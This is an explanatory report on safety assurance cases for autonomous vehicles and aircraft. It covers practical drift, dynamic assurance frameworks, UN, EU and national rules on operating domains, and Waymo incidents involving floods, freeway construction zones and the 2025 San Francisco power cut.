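Practical drift is the gradual departure of a system in operation from its approved level of risk. It often starts with sensible adjustments. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, for example, an operator might allow a slightly bigger deviation from the centreline to save time. Nothing goes wrong, so the adjustment becomes normal and another follows. Three changes that each multiply the risk by 1.5 more than triple it. Broad risk categories can conceal this increase. In the taxiing example, the first change raised the calculated risk by half, but the aircraft stayed in the same "low" category.

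An accident-free record is poor evidence against drift because it is almost as likely after the drift as before it. With both barriers relaxed, the chance of an overrun is 2.4 in 10,000, so the aircraft has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without one, compared with 98% at the baseline. The operator would need about 12,500 operations without an overrun to have strong evidence against the higher rate. Failures of perception failover are much more frequent, so the operator can use them to detect a problem sooner.

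In the slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) propose a rule for updating thresholds. If an event occurred 10 times in 200 runs, its estimated probability is 5%, and engineers should expect 2 occurrences in the next 40 runs. If they observe 5, the new estimate is 15/240, or 6.25%, and they recalculate the overall risk. If the risk exceeds the target, they should stop operation. If it has risen but is still below the target, they can improve a barrier or accept the increase.

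The rule needs that fixed target. After the bad run, the expected number for the next 40 rises from 2 to 2.5, and a threshold based on it would rise too. A slow deterioration could raise the threshold a little each time, making the indicator more tolerant as the system got worse.

### What different frameworks update

An assurance case that changes with operational data is often called a dynamic assurance case. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Asaadi, Denney and colleagues, 2020) proposed the idea as a general framework for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, along with a system architecture to support it. In the later slides, Denney and colleagues describe two loops. During a taxi run, the system forecasts the uncertainty in its cross-track error and the chance that the error will exceed its limit. Between runs, engineers revise the probabilities of events and barrier failures.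 Denney and colleagues advise against frequent changes to the argument itself, reasoning that an argument that needs changing after operation was invalid from the start.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that completes the assurance argument while the system is running. Before deployment, engineers verify the software that makes the adaptations and leave blanks in a GSN argument for facts they can't yet know. During operation, each change of configuration produces evidence that fills the blanks.

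One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that measures the ocean with several sensors. It has to take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. When a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors that meet both requirements, and it stops the vehicle if it finds none within 2 seconds. Engineers can verify the stopping rule in advance, but they can gather the evidence about accuracy and energy only in service, because it depends on how the sensors are performing at the time.

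ENTRUST is close to what a self-restricting car needs, since each new set of limits would come with a record of the evidence used to classify it as safe. But the same model is used to choose the configuration and to produce that evidence. If the model overestimates a sensor's accuracy, the vehicle adopts a bad configuration and the assurance case wrongly supports it. ENTRUST also assumes that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct, so other parts of the case have to justify those assumptions.

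*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) adds a third period, after someone has modified the system. Labels on each claim give its monitor, the lowest acceptable confidence and the estimated cost of replacing its evidence. If confidence drops below the limit, the claim reopens. After a software update, engineers classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then use cost and importance to safety to decide which evidence to replace first.

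| Framework | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic assurance cases, as described by Denney and colleagues | Risk forecasts; probabilities and thresholds for events and barriers | Forecasts during each run, the rest between runs |
| ENTRUST, by Calinescu and colleagues | Evidence for the current configuration | After each reconfiguration |
| Continuous assurance, by Abeywickrama and colleagues | Status of claims, confidence and evidence | In design, in operation and after modifications |

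Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design part. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a second. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plug-in reruns the model checker and regenerates the argument. This prevents copying errors, but it can reproduce a mistaken claim. They describe one property as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The printed formula requires only that, at some point, the radiation is at that level while the robot is in that mode, so a robot that ignored every later warning could still satisfy it.

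In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues connect the assurance case to the software people use to supervise a fleet of rovers. Their case initially assumes that two checks each catch 99% of large position errors. The rovers' monitors send back data for re-evaluating such assumptions, so a specific person can see when a number in the case is no longer true.

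None of these systems determines by itself what a change in the data means. Zheng and colleagues point out that a shift in a system's inputs may invalidate the calibration behind one of its thresholds, even if it doesn't immediately make the system unsafe. They regard rules for revising claims in such cases as an open research problem.

### Should a system trade safety margin for performance?

A vehicle designed for the worst case gives up performance most of the time. In the earlier example with a detection range of 75 metres, the car could travel at 25 metres per second with normal braking but only 19.8 with weak braking. If wet roads cause the weak braking, a car that always assumes a wet road drives about a fifth slower than it could on dry roads.

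Some researchers would let the system adjust its margin to the situation. Denney and Pai attribute this approach to Trapp and Weiss, and to Reich and Trapp. It is a good idea because a fixed margin is too large in easy conditions, and people may refuse to use a needlessly slow system. Worst-case assumptions can also add risk, because a car that withdraws too readily hands over control more often.

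Denney and Pai object that such trade-offs can start practical drift. They want a safety case to cover the worst credible effects at all times, and to treat a relaxed barrier as a departure that engineers must measure. In their taxiing example, each relaxation has a reasonable purpose, and the problem appears only when someone adds up the effects.

The disagreement is narrower than it first seems, because Denney and Pai also want to identify barriers that an operator can relax without reducing safety. A restricted domain is itself a way of adjusting limits to the situation. Relaxing a margin is acceptable if engineers assessed the rule for doing so beforehand, against a fixed target, as with a speed limit calculated from measured braking. This rules out a supervisor allowing a larger deviation because last month went well.

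Even a rule that engineers have assessed adds a new way to fail, because the system can misjudge the situation. If the car mistakes a wet road for a dry one and drives at 25 metres per second, it needs about 117 metres to stop but can detect an obstacle only 75 metres away. It would hit a stationary lorry at about 57 km/h. The worst-case design doesn't depend on that judgement, so anyone who replaces it has to include the chance of this mistake in the vehicle's risk estimate.

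## What standards and regulators require, and what deployed systems do

Most of the methods described so far are optional. The requirements depend on the country and on whether the vehicle drives or flies, and some of the most important rules are not yet in force.

### The United Nations rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two texts that share a technical basis. Their legal force differs, as Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, typically including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group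 that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each government in that group decides whether to write it into national law.

Both texts require a safety case showing that the manufacturer's system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or designated assessor reviews the case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, show that their simulations and track tests are credible, and report significant events in service.

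The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The rules on leaving the operating domain distinguish systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that don't. If that person is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to the supplier AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026).

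Under mutual recognition, a single authority's review can matter in dozens of countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A weak review in one country could therefore allow vehicles with a weak safety case onto the roads of the others.

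### The European Union's rules on domain limits

The EU has binding rules on the limits of the operating domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and vehicles that park themselves. The European Commission amended it in March 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed a cap on the number of self-parking vehicles that authorities can approve.

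In the 2022 text, the manufacturer sets the operating limits, but the system must recognise at least rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate when it will leave those limits. When it reaches the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place and aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause has gone. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, though the regulation does not use the term "safety case".

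The braking figure affects how fast a car can go in fog. The illustrative car with a detection range of 60 metres could travel at 22.1 metres per second if it braked at 5 metres per second squared. If it braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would need 72 metres to stop from that speed. It would have to travel at no more than 20 metres per second to complete an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre within the distance it can see. The regulation allows harder braking in an emergency, so the higher speed isn't illegal, but a gentle stop from that speed would rely on the road beyond the detection range being clear.

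A domain that links fog to speed creates a further difficulty. Suppose it permits moderate fog at 30 km/h, and a car travelling at 50 km/h enters such fog. The car is outside its domain and, read literally, the boundary rule requires it to stop, although slowing to 30 km/h would bring it back inside. Elsewhere, the regulation lists a temporary reduction in speed as a possible response to reaching a boundary, so it is not entirely clear that the car must stop. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the car slow down before it reaches the boundary, as the duty to anticipate exits also suggests.

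The rules on recording are less helpful to an investigator because they do not require a record of temporary restrictions. The system must log each minimal risk manoeuvre, failure and request to a remote operator, with the time, position and software version. After a crash in fog, the log might show when the car began its emergency stop but not the speed limit it had calculated a minute earlier.

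### National rules and voluntary standards

Germany and Switzerland use different legal terms for an automated driving system, but *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes their rules as imposing the same core duties as the EU's. The system must recognise its domain limits and technical faults by itself and reach a minimal risk condition.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If a system relies on a person to take over and that person fails to do so, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which allows it to leave a motorway lane instead of stopping in it.

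According to IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche*, the UK uses a formal authorisation process to determine whether a vehicle can drive safely without human control or supervision, and companies may describe only authorised vehicles as self-driving.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft UN template, including its requirement for a valid safety case. A country that decides it can't adopt the template only has to tell the UN forum why. In October, NHTSA sent the UN group a list of possible chapters for further work. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the list includes the safety case, work zones and remote assistance. For now, federal regulators act mainly through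 recalls and investigations after something has gone wrong, while states such as California decide who may operate.

Manufacturers can also follow voluntary standards, which become binding only if a law or a contract refers to them.

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for an autonomous product |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working camera that sees poorly in fog |
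| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including the argument for it |
| ISO 34503 | 2023 | A vocabulary and format for describing an operating domain |

A company could describe a car's operating domain fully in the ISO 34503 format and still build a car that can't detect when it has left that domain. UL 4600 comes closest to covering all three points because it requires the safety case to address the domain and what happens when the vehicle leaves it, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the vehicle.

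### Aviation

Aviation authorities have published more guidance than law on machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2025) states that no certification process for AI-based aviation systems exists yet. EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them (level 2), and the agency intends to extend it to autonomous systems (level 3). A controller that steers an aircraft and itself decides when to stop would probably belong to level 3, so the existing guidance covers it only in part.

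Under EASA's objectives, an applicant should document the system's operating domain, including specific limitations and assumptions, then define the parameters of the machine-learning component's own domain and trace them back to the system's. Developers also use this narrower domain to specify how the component behaves on out-of-distribution inputs. EASA doesn't prescribe tools or methods for any of this. Werner and colleagues propose some, but warn that meeting the objectives they address would not complete an assurance case. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which they expected to publish in 2026.

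The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, which don't change in service. Those regulations require that a system perform its intended function and that its designer mitigate failures to an acceptable level. However, the detailed software guidance is inadequate for learned systems because it relies on traceable requirements. Learning systems, which continue to change in service, may need new regulations.

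The FAA wants to gain experience in lower-risk uses first, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, and is agreeing requirements with companies project by project. If conditions in service differ from those the developer considered, the FAA would use the same continued-safety programmes as for other aircraft systems. Its roadmap is a non-binding plan.

Boeing and EASA have taken a similar approach, using a real project to establish regulatory requirements for safety-related AI. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated experimental machine-learning systems for automated taxiing and runway safety. It demonstrated the taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, at NASA's Ames Research Center. A successful demonstration helps by forcing both sides to decide what evidence would be enough, but it isn't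 an approval.

### Who narrows the domain in practice

Robotaxis are the best-documented vehicles that restrict their own operation on public roads. Waymo's cars react to what their sensors detect, but the records for Waymo show that the company imposes much of the restriction itself, by closing roads, cities or whole services to its fleet.

| Condition | Response on board | Response by the company |
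|---|---|---|
| Failed traffic signals | Treats the junction as a four-way stop, sometimes after asking a person to confirm | Paused the San Francisco service |
| Flooded road | Slowed down and drove in (April 2026) | Limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur; suspended service in four cities |
| Freeway construction | Since June 2026, slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone | Restricted and later paused freeway driving |

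A company can use information that a car lacks. In December 2025, Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area after an official flash flood warning, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The warning let the company act before any car reached water. But such decisions can be slow, and they affect every vehicle in the area, including those on dry streets.

Public authorities impose restrictions too. San Francisco officials expect Waymo's cars to obey electronic boundaries around emergency scenes, and California can bar a company from a class of road. An assurance case therefore has to state who or what enforces each limit. A claim that "the car avoids flooded roads" needs different evidence depending on whether the car relies on a camera, a map or a duty manager who reads weather warnings.

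### Two floods in San Antonio

On 4 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio, Texas, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 April, another empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It slowed down, drove into the water and ended up in a creek, where searchers found it four days later. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo introduced flood restrictions after the second event (The Washington Times, 2026) and filed a recall on 30 April. NHTSA (2026) lists 3,791 affected systems and describes the defect as software that may allow a vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (The Next Web, 2026). In late May, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather.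 SFist (2026) links that decision partly to cars driving into flooded areas.

This bears on the claim about the fallback, because the car slowed down when it should have stopped or turned back. Its reduced speed suggests that the software had detected something unusual. Slowing down works in fog because the car can again stop within the range of its sensors, but no speed is safe in deep, moving water. A system designed to slow down whenever conditions worsen will make the same mistake at a missing bridge.

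The earlier flood gave the company 16 days' warning that its cars could enter high water, although a single event doesn't show how likely it was to happen again.

### Freeway construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, sets out a longer sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
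| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| From 20 April | A company safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving until measures for planned closures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
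| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software |

The official description of the defect combines two faults. Cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, which a better detector would correct. They also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so even a car with a better detector might detect the cones and still choose the closed lane.

The April measures improved the response to freeway closures, and Waymo lifted the restriction once they were in place. In May, cars failed differently, by passing between cones. Lifting a restriction after fixing the known cause is reasonable when that cause is a dirty lens, but here it was a general weakness in recognising roadworks, and the first six events had exposed only part of it.

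Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, probably because cars with the same software met the same roadworks. Thirteen independent events would determine a rate to within a factor of about two, at 95% confidence. But if the events are three independent clusters, the true rate of clusters could be almost three times higher or five times lower than the observed one. If Waymo had closed the affected stretch to its fleet as soon as the first car went wrong on 18 May, it might have kept some of the other six out.

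The new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the remedy added a form of runtime restriction, but it didn't end the problem. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo attributed the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

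According to the recall report, the software would "improve the recognition" of construction zones. Recognition can improve even if cars keep driving into the zones. A falsifiable claim would have set a maximum number of entries per 1,000 construction zones encountered, which could then have been checked against the November events.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that the outage began at around 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later. At 4 p.m., Waymo told a newspaper that its robotaxis were still serving the city. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was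 blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., almost five hours after the outage began, and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in these requests had delayed responses and added to congestion.

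A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each need a one-minute answer once every ten hours. On average, fewer than two people are busy, so a team of five is more than enough on a normal day. In a power cut, each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in ten of them. The fleet then makes 16 requests a minute, but the team can answer only five. After ten minutes, about 100 cars are stopped in the road, waiting for an answer. The normal-day estimate assumes that cars ask for help independently, but a power cut makes hundreds ask at once.

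A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, staff had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, whereas GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. The figure is more plausible as a count of stops than of cars, since Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in all its cities and one car can stop several times.

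California's two regulators said they were looking into the event. The hearing was a political inquiry rather than a technical investigation, but its record is still good evidence about the claim on side effects. The harm came from many cars stopping at once to wait for confirmation, on streets that ambulances and fire engines needed, although no single car was reckless to wait.

The EU's rule on stopping in the safest possible place might not have prevented this, even if it had applied. The rule covers cars performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a car that stops to wait for an answer may still count as operating normally. An assurance case should therefore limit how long a car may wait in a junction and specify what it does if nobody answers.

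After the event, Waymo planned a fleet-wide software update to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Giving the cars information about the outage should reduce requests. The assurance case would also need to show that enough people are available to handle the remaining requests, including after an earthquake, when roads and mobile networks may fail along with the traffic signals.

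### What outsiders can inspect

Under the UN rules, the main reader of a safety case will be the approval authority or a designated assessor. EU approval authorities, or technical services working for them, already assess manufacturers' documentation. The EU regulation requires an operating manual that lists the vehicle's restrictions. The manufacturer has to provide it only to the authority, owners, operators and other relevant public bodies, so researchers and residents have no right to it under that provision.

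In the United States, recall reports are among the most useful public documents, but manufacturers write them and leave out much of what an assessor would need. In Waymo's report on construction zones, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, although the defect description partly explains it. The report also omits how many miles the cars had driven on freeways and how many construction zones they had handled correctly. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or check whether the June software lowered it.

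The figure of 7,000 dark signals is a rare published count of successes, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate from it. They don't know how many of the long stops happened at dark signals, or whether the 7,000 crossings include cars that blocked a junction for ten minutes before someone answered.

At the March hearing, supervisors asked for some of the missing numbers. Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption and described improvements, including better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. They declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators the company has per car, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Waymo may have commercial reasons to keep its staffing secret, but the number of operators per car largely determines whether the fleet will block the streets in the next power cut,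 and the city's emergency services have to plan without knowing that number.
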